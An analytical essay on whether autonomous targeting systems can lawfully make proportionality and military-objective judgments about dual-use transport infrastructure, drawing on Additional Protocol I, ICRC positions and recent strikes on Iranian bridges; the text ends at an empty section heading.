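# Can autonomous targeting make proportionality judgments about dual-use infrastructure?

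## The rule, the objects and the systems

In the law of armed conflict, proportionality limits attacks on lawful targets. An army may strike an enemy fuel depot knowing that the blast will probably kill civilians nearby, but not if the civilian harm it expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage it anticipates. The people who plan and order attacks have always made that judgment. "Autonomous targeting" loosely describes machines taking over some of the work of finding, choosing and striking targets, which raises the question of how much of the judgment they can make. Dual-use infrastructure such as bridges, railways and ports is a hard test because the same structure often carries both an army's ammunition and a town's ambulances.

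### The proportionality rule

The main text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The rule appears in three places in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Article 51(5)(b) prohibits as indiscriminate any attack that "may be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life" which "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Injury to civilians and damage to civilian property also count, alone or combined with deaths. "Incidental" means that the attacker is aiming at something else.

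Article 57(2)(a)(iii) repeats the formula and requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to refrain from launching a disproportionate one. Article 57(2)(b) extends the duty beyond that decision. If it "becomes apparent" that the harm would be excessive, or that the target is not a military one, the attack must stop. The Protocol does not specify who must stop it. This omission matters little when there is a pilot in the cockpit, but it becomes more important when the aircraft is uncrewed.

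Treaties bind only the states that join them. According to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the Protocol by June 2025, but the United States, Iran and Pakistan had not, though they signed it in 1977. They are still subject to customary law, the rules that grow out of what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2005), part of the ICRC's study of customary law, concludes that state practice establishes the rule as custom in both wars between states and internal wars.

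Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck recount that France voted against Article 51 because it thought the complexity of paragraph 5 would hamper a country defending itself against an invader, though it entered no reservation to the provision when it later ratified the Protocol. Several other states worried that the principle endangered civilians, but they offered no alternative. American practice is consistent with the custom study. Defence Online (2016) reported that a revision of the US military's Law of War Manual treats refraining from attacks expected to cause excessive harm as a requirement. So the rule binds the United States and Iran, which are not parties to the Protocol, as well as Russia and Ukraine, which are.

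### What a reasonable commander would have expected

The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that an attack is judged by what could be expected when the commander decided to strike. A commander who had good grounds to think a bridge was empty has not broken the rule because a bus drove onto it in the last second. But a commander who went ahead expecting civilian deaths far out of proportion to the military gain has broken it, even if the bridge turned out to be deserted. Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this body of law is badly suited to giving the public the clarity it wants straight after a strike that kills civilians. This is true at least of proportionality, because the casualty count can't show whether a strike broke the rule without information about what the attacker knew and hoped to gain, and armies seldom publish either.

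Commanders cannot avoid the rule by failing to seek information. The ICRC holds in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, that commanders must base their decisions on information from all sources reasonably available to them at the time, and must do everything feasible to obtain the information a meaningful assessment needs. "Feasible" means practically possible given both the military and humanitarian circumstances. The US Department of Defense has its own guidance in its manual, where in 2023 it revised the section on assessing information in attacks and added another on verifying that targets are military objectives.

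Proportionality is usually judged by the standard of a reasonable military commander in the actual commander's position, who knows what that commander knew or should have found out. The phrase is not in the Protocol. Much of its use stems from a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the international tribunal in The Hague. In its 2000 report, the committee proposed applying the values of the "reasonable military commander", but conceded that commanders with different training and experience would not always agree in close cases. In 2003, in the trial of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the tribunal's judges used the similar standard of a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the information available.

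Under either wording, the belief has to be one that a competent and conscientious person could have held, so sincerity is not enough. The standard also describes a person, so a computer's output counts as part of what that person knew. Whether a reasonable commander would have trusted the output presumably depends on how well the commander understood when the software goes wrong.

In the ICRC casebook's order, proportionality is considered only after the weapon and tactic, and then the target, are found lawful. An object is a lawful target only if it is a military objective, which means roughly that it contributes to the enemy's military action and that its loss would bring a definite advantage at the time. If it fails that test, no attack on it is lawful, however few civilians are near. If it passes, an attack is still unlawful if the expected incidental harm is excessive. *The principle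 of proportionality*, an explainer from the Swedish aid organisation Diakonia, applies this rule "even if there is a clear military target". In a short explainer, the ICRC treats precaution as an additional condition, under which an attacker must have taken all feasible steps to avoid or reduce the harm, even harm that would not have been excessive.

### Why transport is so often dual-use

Armies move most of their heavy supplies over roads, railways and quays that civilians built and still use, because a separate military network would be very expensive and stand idle in peacetime. Military and civilian traffic also share routes because only some river crossings can bear a loaded truck and only some harbours are deep enough for a cargo ship. The same port cranes may lift grain one day and artillery shells the next.

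"Dual-use" describes such objects but is not a third legal category between military and civilian. The Guide to Humanitarian Law states that a military objective "cannot be confused with a civilian object", even when the object is dual-use. A bridge is therefore either a military objective or a civilian object at any given time, though its status can change. The ICRC distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, from those that become military objectives through their location, purpose or use, such as a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. Once those forces have crossed, the bridge may no longer be a military objective.

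When a bridge does qualify as a military objective, the expected harm to civilians who depend on it still counts in the proportionality assessment. Much of that harm is indirect, such as patients dying because an ambulance can no longer cross the river, or food not arriving. Specialists call these reverberating effects. The ICRC holds that an attacker must count them wherever they are reasonably foreseeable, however distant in time or place. They may well be most of the harm from attacks on transport, since a night strike on an empty bridge might kill nobody directly.

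### Four things "autonomous targeting" can mean

There is no agreed international definition of an autonomous weapon (US Congressional Research Service, 2026). The term "autonomous targeting" is even less precise, covering at least four arrangements that assign very different amounts of the work to a machine.

In the most modest kind of system, software only makes estimates, and a human planner does everything else. The planner chooses the bridge, the bomb and the time of the strike, and a program estimates how many people the blast would reach (a collateral damage estimate) or how much freight crosses the bridge in a day. Even this is harder to build into AI targeting tools than it sounds. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) write in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality assessments and collateral damage estimation into such systems, and that doing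 so is arguably not technically possible.

Software can also recommend targets. Decision-support systems sift intelligence and propose targets, sometimes with a ranking or a weapon, for a person to approve or reject. Assaad and Dorsey discuss Lavender and Gospel, two systems that Israel has used in Gaza, which generate so many targets that they put pressure on the people who must check them. They also say that the American system Maven began as a tool for analysing video, but its operators found they could use it for targeting. A program can therefore move from estimating to recommending without anyone designing it to. On their reading of the law, the commander remains responsible for proportionality throughout.

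Terminal guidance comes at the other end of the process, after a person has chosen the target. Software then steers the weapon onto it, typically because jamming has cut the radio link. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that circles until it dives on a target and explodes). These versions could pursue a selected target after losing contact, but a human pilot flew them most of the way and gave up control only for the final dive. The ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous merely because it can lock on to a pre-defined target.

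The remaining arrangement is an autonomous weapon system in the strict sense. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines this as a system that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, uses a very similar definition. It explains that such a weapon carries a target profile, a general description such as a shape or a heat signature, and strikes when its sensors find a match. The person who activates the weapon therefore decides earlier than usual, based on assumptions about later conditions, and will not necessarily know what it will hit, where or when.

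Autonomous weapons are already in use. Israel's Harpy drone was targeting radar emitters in the early 1990s, and Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous. The ICRC reports that most such weapons still attack objects such as missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians and with a human supervisor who can intervene.

The lines between the arrangements are not always clear. Just Security reports that the maker of the Altius drones has marketed them as weapons that an operator merely supervises, but in 2023 its chief executive described a person making the final decision on each strike. Whether a weapon is autonomous can therefore depend on how an army uses it. Another example in Just Security is hypothetical. A swarm is sent against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the swarm arrives. If the drones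 then search for the individual tanks, it is no longer clear that a person selected the targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating targeting software as a weapon system, which would move much of what now counts as decision support into the strict category. The American definitions may also change, because a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

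Because a bridge stays in place, a person can choose a specific one in advance and send a drone to it. The software on board then provides only terminal guidance. If the drone instead patrols fifty kilometres of river with orders to hit any bridge carrying armoured vehicles, it is choosing its own target. In the first case, someone could have weighed the value of destroying that bridge against the needs of the town that uses it. In the second, the ICRC's view is that whoever activates the drone must be satisfied beforehand that every strike it might make, anywhere on that stretch and at any time during the patrol, would be lawful.

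### The judgment in five parts

Judging proportionality involves several quite different tasks, so whether a machine can do it is too broad a question to answer. The Protocol's wording suggests dividing the judgment into five tasks.

| Part | Basis in the Protocol | What someone has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying the object | Articles 52(2) and 57(2)(a)(i) | Whether the bridge is a military objective now |
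| Estimating civilian harm | "may be expected to cause" | Whom the attack will kill or injure and what it will damage, directly and indirectly |
| Estimating military advantage | "concrete and direct", "anticipated" | What the enemy will lose, and for how long |
| Comparing the two | "excessive" | Whether the harm is too great for the gain |
| Keeping the result current | Article 57(2)(b) | Whether anything has changed that must stop the attack |

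Estimates of harm and advantage are predictions, and events can in principle show them to be wrong. That makes them the natural place to look for help from software, though they are still difficult. *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018) is a whole research paper on the harm side alone. Comparing harm with advantage is a different sort of task. Diakonia calls the rule one of the hardest in this body of law to apply because it balances two factors "with little relevance to each other". Observing the outcome of an attack cannot show that a given number of deaths was too many for a given delay to the enemy. The parts of the judgment are also not independent in practice. A smaller bomb may spare the houses at the bridgehead but leave a span standing that trucks can still use, which changes both estimates.

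Whether a machine can do one of these tasks well is also a separate question from whether the law allows it to. Boulanin and colleagues trace much of the disagreement among states and experts to two views of what the law is for. On one view, the law regulates effects, so an army may use any mixture of people and machines as long as the expected and actual results are lawful. On the other, which the ICRC holds, the law also requires humans to make certain evaluations themselves. The first view allows a machine, in principle, to do all five parts if it does them well enough. Under the second, using that machine could still be unlawful if it replaced an evaluation that a human must make.

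### An invented bridge

Suppose two states are at war and one is considering an attack on a road bridge behind the other's lines. The bridge carries 300 tonnes of military supplies a day towards a force that needs 400. Another route to the same force can carry 250 tonnes a day.

The bridge also links a town of 50,000 people to its only hospital, and ambulances make 10 emergency transfers across it daily. Without the bridge, they would have to take a detour that adds 90 minutes. Repair would take 60 days.

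A real planning staff would have ranges and guesses instead of the single figures in this example, and some of the guesses would be weeks old. Even exact figures would not include how many of the patients could survive another 90 minutes in an ambulance, or what the force at the end of the road would do if it ran short of supplies.

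## Deciding whether a bridge, railway or port may be attacked at all

The 300 tonnes of military supplies that cross the invented bridge each day are not enough on their own to make it a lawful target. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I limits military objectives to objects that "by their nature, location, purpose or use make an effective contribution to military action". Destroying, capturing or neutralising them must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The attacker has to establish the contribution and the advantage separately, as Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of armed conflict, stresses in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (Just Security, July 2026), a primer on the strikes against infrastructure in the Ukraine and Iran wars.

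How much civilians depend on the bridge makes no difference at this stage. In Schmitt's example, a power plant that supplies a command post contributes to military action even if nearly all its electricity goes to civilians. The effect on the town's ambulances counts only later, in the proportionality assessment.

The test also applies to each object separately, so an attacker cannot declare the enemy's whole railway network a military objective and then attack its parts one by one. In July 2026 President Trump threatened to destroy "ONE BRIDGE OR POWER PLANT" each time Iran shot at a ship in the Strait of Hormuz. Schmitt writes that carrying out the threat would be unlawful unless the bridges and plants first qualified as military objectives.

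Evidence about one object can still bear on the next. Davit Khachatryan discusses how far it can do so in *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* (2026), published on Articles of War, a blog of the US military academy at West Point. Since mid-July 2026, Ukrainian drones have struck more than twenty warehouses of Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, which has about 200 major sites. Khachatryan accepts that what an attacker has verified at some warehouses may inform its view of another, but argues that the larger the network is, the stronger the evidence must be. A national railway can have thousands of bridges, so this requirement is a serious obstacle to any software that classifies objects by resemblance.

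### Nature, location, purpose and use

The contribution must be real but need not be large or direct. IRSEM, a French military research institute, says that an object contributes if it enables the forces using it or sheltering in it to carry out their operations, and gives a bridge as an example (2025). Schmitt counts logistics as a contribution, so a railway far behind the front can qualify.

An object contributes by its nature when its inherent character is military, as with a fighter jet, even one parked in a hangar. Schmitt holds that civilian infrastructure never qualifies this way. An expert manual on air and missile warfare suggested that main transport arteries are military objectives by nature, but a study group of the International Law Association, which included Schmitt, concluded that they qualify, if at all, through use or purpose. The disagreement matters in practice because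 an object's nature is permanent. A railway that was military by nature would pass the first half of the test throughout the war, even in a month when it carried only commuters.

Most transport infrastructure can therefore qualify only under the other three criteria. A bridge can qualify by location if its loss would cut the enemy's resupply, and by use if military supplies are passing over it now. The hypothetical bridge qualifies by use and perhaps by location.

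Purpose means intended future use, and is the hardest of the four criteria to apply. Armies want it because otherwise they would have to wait until tanks were on a bridge before attacking it. But nearly any road bridge could carry an army truck one day, so the capacity for military use cannot be enough by itself. Schmitt requires evidence from which a reasonable commander could conclude that the enemy will use the object militarily, which rules out worst-case assumptions.

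Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who both teach law at West Point, read the criterion more broadly in *Dual-Purpose Objects* (Articles of War, 2026). They argue that states have long treated some civilian infrastructure as targetable because of its design intent or "latent military potential". Their examples include 3D printers, which can switch from making phone cases to making drone frames when someone loads a different file. This reading might cover a railway bridge that the enemy built to bear tanks but has so far used only for freight. Alcala and Nasu add that nobody should presume such objects targetable, and that the attacker must still show a military contribution and a military advantage in the circumstances. Even so, their reading gives much more weight to what an object could do, and it is easier to program a system to assess that than to assess what an enemy intends.

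An attacker considering a port must also decide where one object ends and another begins. In Schmitt's example of a fuel depot where only certain tanks hold military fuel, only those tanks are candidates for attack. By the same reasoning, unloading ammunition at a quay does not make the grain terminal beside it a target. Within a single building, however, the majority view is that military use of one part makes the whole building a military objective. Schmitt prefers a minority view, under which the rest stays civilian if the attacker can identify the military part and strike it alone. Labelling a satellite image "port" is therefore not enough for software to identify a lawful target.

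A few objects keep special protection even after they qualify as military objectives. A road along the top of a dam may be a supply route, but Additional Protocol I severely restricts attacks that could release the water. It also restricts attacks on objects that civilians need to survive, which could include the food in a port's warehouses.

### What the attacker gains

Once an object contributes to military action, destroying it usually brings some advantage. But for Schmitt, the second half of the test excludes gains that are merely political, economic or psychological, including pressure on the enemy to negotiate. An arbitral commission on the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia blurred this distinction when it counted "effective pressure to end an armed conflict" as an evident military advantage. If such pressure were enough, an attacker could justify destroying almost any bridge that civilians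 rely on.

An attack can also lose its military advantage if the enemy has an alternative. Alcala and Nasu give the example of a server that holds military satellite images. Destroying it may gain the attacker nothing if the enemy has copies elsewhere. For a bridge, the alternative is another crossing. In the worked example, the force needs 400 tonnes a day and the other route can carry 250, so losing the bridge would leave the force at least 150 tonnes a day short. If the other route could carry 400, the attacker might gain only a brief delay while the trucks turned round.

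Under the same requirement, a bridge regains civilian status once its military use has stopped and the attacker has no reasonable basis to expect it to resume.

### When the attacker is unsure

Under Article 52(3), if it is unclear whether an object "normally dedicated to civilian purposes" is in military use, the attacker must presume that it is not. The treaty's examples are places of worship, dwellings and schools.

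Whether a bridge belongs on that list is debatable. Nasu and Sean Watts, also of West Point, argue in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that it does not, because installations and means of transport do not ordinarily serve civilians alone and so fall outside the presumption. They add that the presumption covers only doubt about use, so it does not protect a bridge that an attacker suspects of qualifying as a military objective by location or purpose. The ICRC appears to read the presumption more broadly, since it applies it to objects that may become military objectives by use, purpose or location. A village bridge that has only ever carried tractors seems a much better candidate for protection than a trunk railway, and the text allows that distinction.

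American policy has moved towards the broader position. Until 2023 the Pentagon's manual denied that any such presumption existed in customary law. The Department of Defense now describes a legal duty to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates they are military objectives. This wording makes no exception for transport. Nasu and Watts object that the duty goes further than the Protocol, because it applies from the outset and not only in cases of doubt. They also consider it unsettled whether the presumption is part of customary law.

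None of this sets a specific level of doubt that a programmer could use. Britain applies the presumption only to "substantial doubt", and Norway's manual weighs the doubt against the consequences of not attacking. A classifier produces a score, and someone has to decide in advance what score permits a strike. Vestner (2024) predicts in *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation* that this will change the law in practice, with statistical certainty at preset levels of probability probably replacing the standard of the reasonable commander. That would make decisions more consistent, but one fixed number could not implement Norway's approach, because the acceptable doubt would vary with the importance of the attack.

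### Ports and railways that pay for the war

An oil terminal may fund an army through export revenue even if it never serves a warship. The United States holds that objects contributing to an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability can be military objectives. Schmitt reports that the Pentagon manual defends this view on the grounds that an object need not contribute to a specific military operation or offer an immediate tactical gain.

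Most states and commentators, including Schmitt, reject the American view. Nearly every productive activity in a country at war brings in revenue, so the argument has no obvious limit. The advantage is also hard to call definite, because lost income affects markets and budgets before it leaves soldiers short of ammunition, and the war may be over by then. The critics still accept that an oil terminal that also fuels the enemy's navy is a military objective by use, whatever it earns.

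Khachatryan sees the war-sustaining view reflected in the Wildberries strikes, although Ukraine has not argued for it. President Zelensky said that warehouses hit in the first wave supplied components for drones. If that is true, their use made them military objectives. But Zelensky also called the campaign "long-range sanctions", and Ukrainian analysts have described damage to the state budget as one of its aims. Khachatryan points out that Wildberries is a marketplace where outside vendors sell to any buyer. A warehouse is a military objective by use if goods are moving through it to the army, but not merely because it holds electronics that any customer could order.

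The dispute matters for automation because a program could estimate a port's export earnings accurately and still be unable to classify the port. The state that writes or buys the software must first choose a legal position on whether those earnings count.

### What a camera can establish

The facts that an attacker needs differ greatly in how visible they are.

| To be established | What sensors and image classifiers can supply | What must come from elsewhere |
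|---|---|---|
| Present use | Numbers and types of vehicles, trains or ships; military equipment in the open | Contents of closed wagons and containers; who will receive them |
| Location | The position of the bridge and the roads leading to it | Which forces depend on that route |
| Purpose | Preparations, such as troops gathering near a crossing | What the enemy intends to do |
| Definite advantage | The condition of other routes and the traffic on them | How far the enemy can reroute, and whether the delay would matter |

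Vestner describes computer vision as software that finds objects in an image and identifies their type. Its output is useful evidence of a railway's present military use when the image shows tanks on flat wagons, but much weaker evidence when the wagons are closed. A locomotive looks the same whether it is pulling wheat or artillery shells, and recognising it does not show whether the enemy has another line. If one in ten freight trains on a line carries military cargo, a weapon that recognises locomotives perfectly and strikes every one will hit nine civilian trains for each military one.

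More information might change that ratio, but better image recognition would not, because the missing facts are not in the image. Software could make a well-founded inference about a train's cargo if it followed the train from an ammunition depot, or compared it with intercepted messages and freight records. Vestner also expects armies to use simulations to predict the military consequences of an attack, and notes that programs already assign levels of military significance to threats in the air and on the ground. All this favours decision-support software at a headquarters, which can draw on many sources, over a drone that has lost its radio link and has only its own camera.

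### The ICRC's case for "military objectives by nature"

The ICRC proposes a treaty rule that would limit autonomous weapon systems to targets that are military objectives by nature. The rule would bar them from attacking a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross or a hotel where troops are temporarily staying.

Its argument rests on the user's duty to be satisfied in advance that every possible strike would be lawful. Users can often meet this duty for a tank, because its contribution to military action varies little. It is harder for a requisitioned civilian vehicle, which contributes only while it is carrying soldiers. Targeting an object for its purpose, meaning its intended future use, is harder still, because the signs of an enemy's intentions depend too much on context for a standard target profile. The ICRC adds that objects that are military by nature are usually easier to tell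 apart from civilian ones. A weapon designed to recognise a type of submarine is unlikely to hit a merchant ship by mistake, but one designed to target utility trucks taken over by soldiers may well hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

The philosopher Nathan Wood disputes the general approach in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026). He argues that the duty to distinguish civilian from military targets falls on the people who attack, and that it restricts particular uses of a weapon rather than the weapon itself. If an autonomous anti-tank weapon might mistake a bulldozer for a tank, using it near a building site could be unlawful, but using it in an empty desert would not be. The commander must therefore know what the system does badly and choose where to use it accordingly.

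Wood's most developed example is an enemy command centre with five to ten civilian staff inside, where proportionality would allow up to twenty civilian deaths. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. An autonomous drone that recognises uniforms and rifles would kill the soldiers but also mistake three to five civilians for fighters, perhaps because it takes a mop for a rifle. Wood concludes that the attacker would have to use the drone, because the law requires the feasible means that does the least harm to civilians.

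This is a good argument against banning a weapon merely because it makes mistakes, but it gives less support to using a drone that patrols a river for bridges. In the command centre case, a person has already identified the building and established that it is a military objective. Nobody has done this for whichever bridge the drone finds. Wood also says that distinguishing targets in wars between regular armies is often "a simple object recognition exercise", with tanks and jet fighters among the examples. Recognising a bridge is easier than determining its legal status, and a drone that has recognised one still hasn't established whether it is a military objective.

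On most river patrols, Wood's case-by-case approach and the ICRC's rule should produce the same answer, because a commander who cannot say what the bridges will be carrying cannot justify the deployment. The two can differ when the commander does know, as on a stretch of river at the front that civilians left months ago, where every vehicle on every bridge belongs to the enemy's army. Wood's approach could allow an autonomous weapon to search for bridges there. The ICRC's rule would forbid that, although it would presumably let the same weapon destroy a pontoon bridge that army engineers had laid next to one of them.

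The rule prohibits some lawful attacks so that no one has to trust each commander's belief that the civilians have gone. That seems reasonable for bridges, because such beliefs go out of date and an attacker can usually find a fixed structure by other means. But a treaty would have to define "nature". If states adopted the reading in the air and missile warfare manual, the rule would still allow autonomous attacks on main railways.

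### Classifying one bridge in advance

A commander can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing the bridge in advance. For the hypothetical bridge, a person examines its traffic and the capacity of the other route, concludes that both halves of the test are satisfied, and sends a drone to attack only that bridge. The drone's software doesn't have to classify anything and provides only terminal guidance, so the ICRC's proposed restriction on autonomous weapons would not apply.

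A bridge, railway or port classified as a military objective must still be one when the drone arrives. The ICRC rejects "sweeping or anticipatory classification" of such objects, because attackers must keep checking a target's status. An assessment made an hour before the strike with recent traffic data is easy to reconcile with that duty, but a list of approved bridges that nobody has reviewed for a month is hard to reconcile with it. What should happen if the facts change after launch is a separate problem.

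Suppose instead that the commander names the bridge but tells the drone to wait nearby and strike only when a military column is crossing. If the bridge is already a military objective because supplies cross it every day, the column affects only the timing and the expected harm. If the bridge qualifies only while the column is on it, the drone's software determines whether the bridge is a military objective. The sensor trigger also brings the drone much closer to the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon.

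Naming the target also becomes less of a safeguard as the list grows. Twenty bridges need twenty separate assessments, because each has its own traffic and alternative routes. If staff approve all twenty because they are on the same railway, they have classified the railway as a whole, which the object-by-object rule does not allow.

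## How states justified recent strikes on bridges and railways

Governments that bomb bridges usually give a short reason, most often that the enemy was moving weapons across them. If that is true, the bridge was probably a military objective. But this reason leaves out how much civilian harm the attacker expected and why it thought that harm was not excessive. The recent wars in Iran, Lebanon and Ukraine have produced many such reasons and much argument about them.

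### The B1 bridge at Karaj

On 2 April 2026, in the fifth week of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US forces bombed the B1 bridge between Tehran and nearby Karaj, and part of it collapsed. The provincial governor's office reported 8 dead and 95 injured, including villagers, travellers and families on a holiday outing, according to bne IntelliNews' *Eight killed as strike destroys Iran's landmark B1 bridge in Karaj* (2026).

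The American explanation came mainly from unnamed officials and was inconsistent. *U.S. bombs Iran's civilian infrastructure for first time after "Stone Ages" threat* (Axios, 2026) cites two of them. One said that Iranian forces were using the bridge to secretly move missiles and missile parts in crates from Tehran to launch sites in western Iran. The other called it a "planned military supply route" for Iran's missile and drone forces, but did not say that anyone was using it yet. Ynet's *US Official* relayed a third explanation from the Wall Street Journal, that the strike would cut supply routes and keep missile and drone components from reaching units around the country.

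Under the first official's account, the bridge would be a military objective by use, but under the second's it would qualify only by purpose, which is harder to show.

US officials told Axios that the bridge had opened in January, while some Iranian press reports said that it was not yet operational. New Lines Magazine reported in *US-Israeli Attacks on Iran Show a Pattern of ‘Double-Tap’ Strikes* that a satellite image from 19 March, two weeks before the attack, showed the bridge still under construction, with only the northern access road apparently paved. Footage from late December had shown cranes at the site. The provincial governor denied that there had been any military activity on the bridge.

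None of this quite rules out the first official's account, since a truck can cross an unpaved surface and builders can do a lot in two weeks. But it makes regular military traffic unlikely, and the officials offered no evidence of such traffic. The second official's account fits the image much better, but its legal claim is weaker.

The strike took place on Sizdah Bedar, the thirteenth day of the Persian new year, when Iranians traditionally picnic outdoors, and families had gathered near the bridge. New Lines verified that at least seven munitions hit the bridge, and a weapons specialist judged them consistent with guided 2,000-pound bombs. In one video, a group sits on a hillside with a picnic basket as smoke rises from the bridge, and a second explosion follows moments later. Iran's Fars News Agency reported that a second strike killed two people after first responders had arrived.

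The interval between strikes matters because bombs that land moments apart may belong to one planned attack on several points of a structure. If rescuers had time to reach the site, the attacker had time to reassess the target, and Article 57(2)(b) required it to stop if excessive harm had become apparent. Wes Bryant, a former US Air Force targeting expert who later led civilian harm assessments at the Pentagon, told New Lines that the pilot could have observed the area in real time before the strike, and certainly before a second one.

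Adil Haque, who teaches the law of armed conflict at Rutgers University, argued in the same article that the attack was disproportionate even if the bridge was a military objective. If nobody was using it, the military advantage was in the future and uncertain, while the expected civilian harm was immediate and very significant. He thought one large explosive would have been enough. He also considers second strikes especially hard to justify, because the first strike has usually achieved part of the military advantage and civilians have since come to help the wounded.

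Haque's point about the advantage is persuasive, since the rule counts only an advantage that is concrete and direct. His other two points depend on facts that the United States has not released. The number of casualties does not prove what the planners expected, and they may have thought the building site was empty. That would be a poor excuse, though, because the date of the holiday is known years ahead and the aircraft could observe the ground. Engineers would have to judge whether one bomb would have been enough. Several bombs on separate spans may delay repairs for much longer than one, so the use of seven does not settle that question.

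The best case for the attack would start from the fact that the bridge was unfinished. Iran was firing missiles at Israel and at states around the Gulf. If American intelligence showed that Iran meant to supply its missile units over the B1 within weeks, destroying the bridge before it opened would deny them the route from the first day. It would also spare civilians most of the indirect harm, because no ambulances or food trucks relied on the bridge yet. If the hypothetical bridge in the worked example were also unfinished, destroying it would disrupt none of the 10 daily emergency transfers, but it would also stop none of the 300 tonnes of military supplies.

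The main weakness of this defence is timing. The people at risk were those on or near the structure, and an attacker can usually wait until picnickers have left before destroying a bridge that is not yet in use. A strike that night might have gained just as much and killed far fewer people. Unless the attack was urgent, it looks hard to reconcile with the duty to take feasible precautions, whether or not it was proportionate.

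President Trump's remarks made the military explanation harder to believe. He celebrated the bridge's collapse on social media and urged Iran to make a deal "before it is too late". Ten days later he said he took out one bridge "just to show them". Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, said the strike's legality would depend on the facts, but he thought its aim was to coerce Tehran. A leader's wish to coerce does not cancel a real military advantage that planners also anticipated, but it makes it reasonable to ask whether anyone estimated that advantage before the order went out.

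### The threat to destroy every bridge

Three days after the B1 strike, Trump announced a "Power Plant Day, and Bridge Day" for the following Tuesday unless Iran reopened the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route it had closed. *Bridge Day and the Law of War* (2026), an analysis on Military.com, objected that he had named bridges as a class and tied their destruction to a political demand. According to the analysis, such wording raises the risk that nobody will examine what each bridge does for the enemy's forces, though it does not make any particular strike unlawful. Even individually lawful strikes might together cause excessive harm.

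A ceasefire followed within days. Trump later threatened again to knock out "every single Bridge" in Iran if its leaders refused his terms. Michael Waltz, the US ambassador to the United Nations, defended him on three television programmes. Waltz argued that infrastructure becomes a legitimate target when an enemy "commingles" military and civilian infrastructure and moves military hardware over it.

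Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz’s Defense of Potential Law of War Violations* gives the fullest reply. It accepts part of Waltz's claim, since a bridge that an army uses will usually be a military objective. But Waltz was answering a question about every bridge and power plant in the country, and each would have to qualify separately. Destroying them all without distinguishing between them would be indiscriminate. Waltz also left out proportionality and precautions.

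The reply's objection on proportionality is that it is unclear what military advantage an attacker would gain from destroying the fifth power plant, the tenth, or the last one, which might be in a remote area with little military use. Its objection on precautions is that a commander whose goal is to destroy all the bridges cannot have considered an alternative to destroying any of them. Both are good arguments against Waltz, and neither requires specifying exactly how much civilian harm is too much.

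Other American military lawyers reached similar conclusions. Rachel VanLandingham, a retired air force lieutenant colonel, told Nawaz and Sagalyn of PBS NewsHour that each bridge needed its own analysis and that most of the threatened targets would fail it. But she accepted that a bridge like the B1 could be a lawful objective as a resupply line. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *US commanders would be in ‘untenable position’*, Geoffrey Corn thought an order to hit all the bridges and power plants would be illegal and put commanders in an impossible position.

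Defenders of attacks on infrastructure mostly argued about how to classify the targets. *Peace Through Strength*, by the American Center for Law and Justice (ACLJ), a conservative advocacy group, called transport bridges "textbook dual-use targets" because they carry both commerce and ballistic missiles. Thomas Trask, a retired general, said the legal case for striking a power plant was easy to make and the harder question was whether it was a smart target (JNS, 2026). Military usefulness is also part of the legal question, since a strike with a small military advantage can justify only minor civilian harm.

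Charles Dunlap, a retired air force general and military lawyer who teaches at Duke University, made a more careful argument for a permissive reading of the law. *There may be legal basis for striking parts of Iran’s electrical grid* (Dunlap, 2026) is about power plants, but much of its reasoning would apply to bridges. Dunlap accepts the American view that objects sustaining the enemy's war effort can be military objectives, and he notes that the Revolutionary Guards control much of Iran's economy. On that view, a railway that serves their factories might qualify even if it carried no troops.

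Dunlap also counts civilian harm more narrowly than Just Security does. He relies on a passage of the Pentagon's manual under which attackers need not consider "remote harms". In its example, deaths count if they occur "very soon" after a hospital loses power. Just Security cites the same manual but concludes that attackers must count reasonably foreseeable harm even when it is indirect. On either reading, a patient who dies during the 90-minute detour around the hypothetical bridge should count. The readings probably differ on someone whose illness worsens during the 60 days of repairs because he has stopped going to the hospital. So the two sides could agree on every prediction about the bridge and still use different totals for civilian harm in the proportionality comparison.

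Dunlap takes a generous view of the military advantage. He includes the reopening of the strait, citing the fuel shortages its closure was already causing and the danger that a long closure would also bring a food crisis. Those harms are serious, but many steps separate disabling one power plant or bridge from reopening a sea lane, and the more steps there are, the harder it is to call the advantage direct.

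Dunlap also invoked reprisal, an otherwise unlawful act that a state may sometimes take to make an enemy stop breaking the law. Just Security answered that Trump and Waltz had described a different purpose, which was to make Iran accept American terms for ending the war. Dunlap's essay supports Waltz much less than its title might suggest. He thought a reprisal unwarranted while the two sides were negotiating, and he called the threat that "a whole civilization will die" seriously wrong. He also advised planners to consider disabling a plant without destroying its generators.

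### The July strikes

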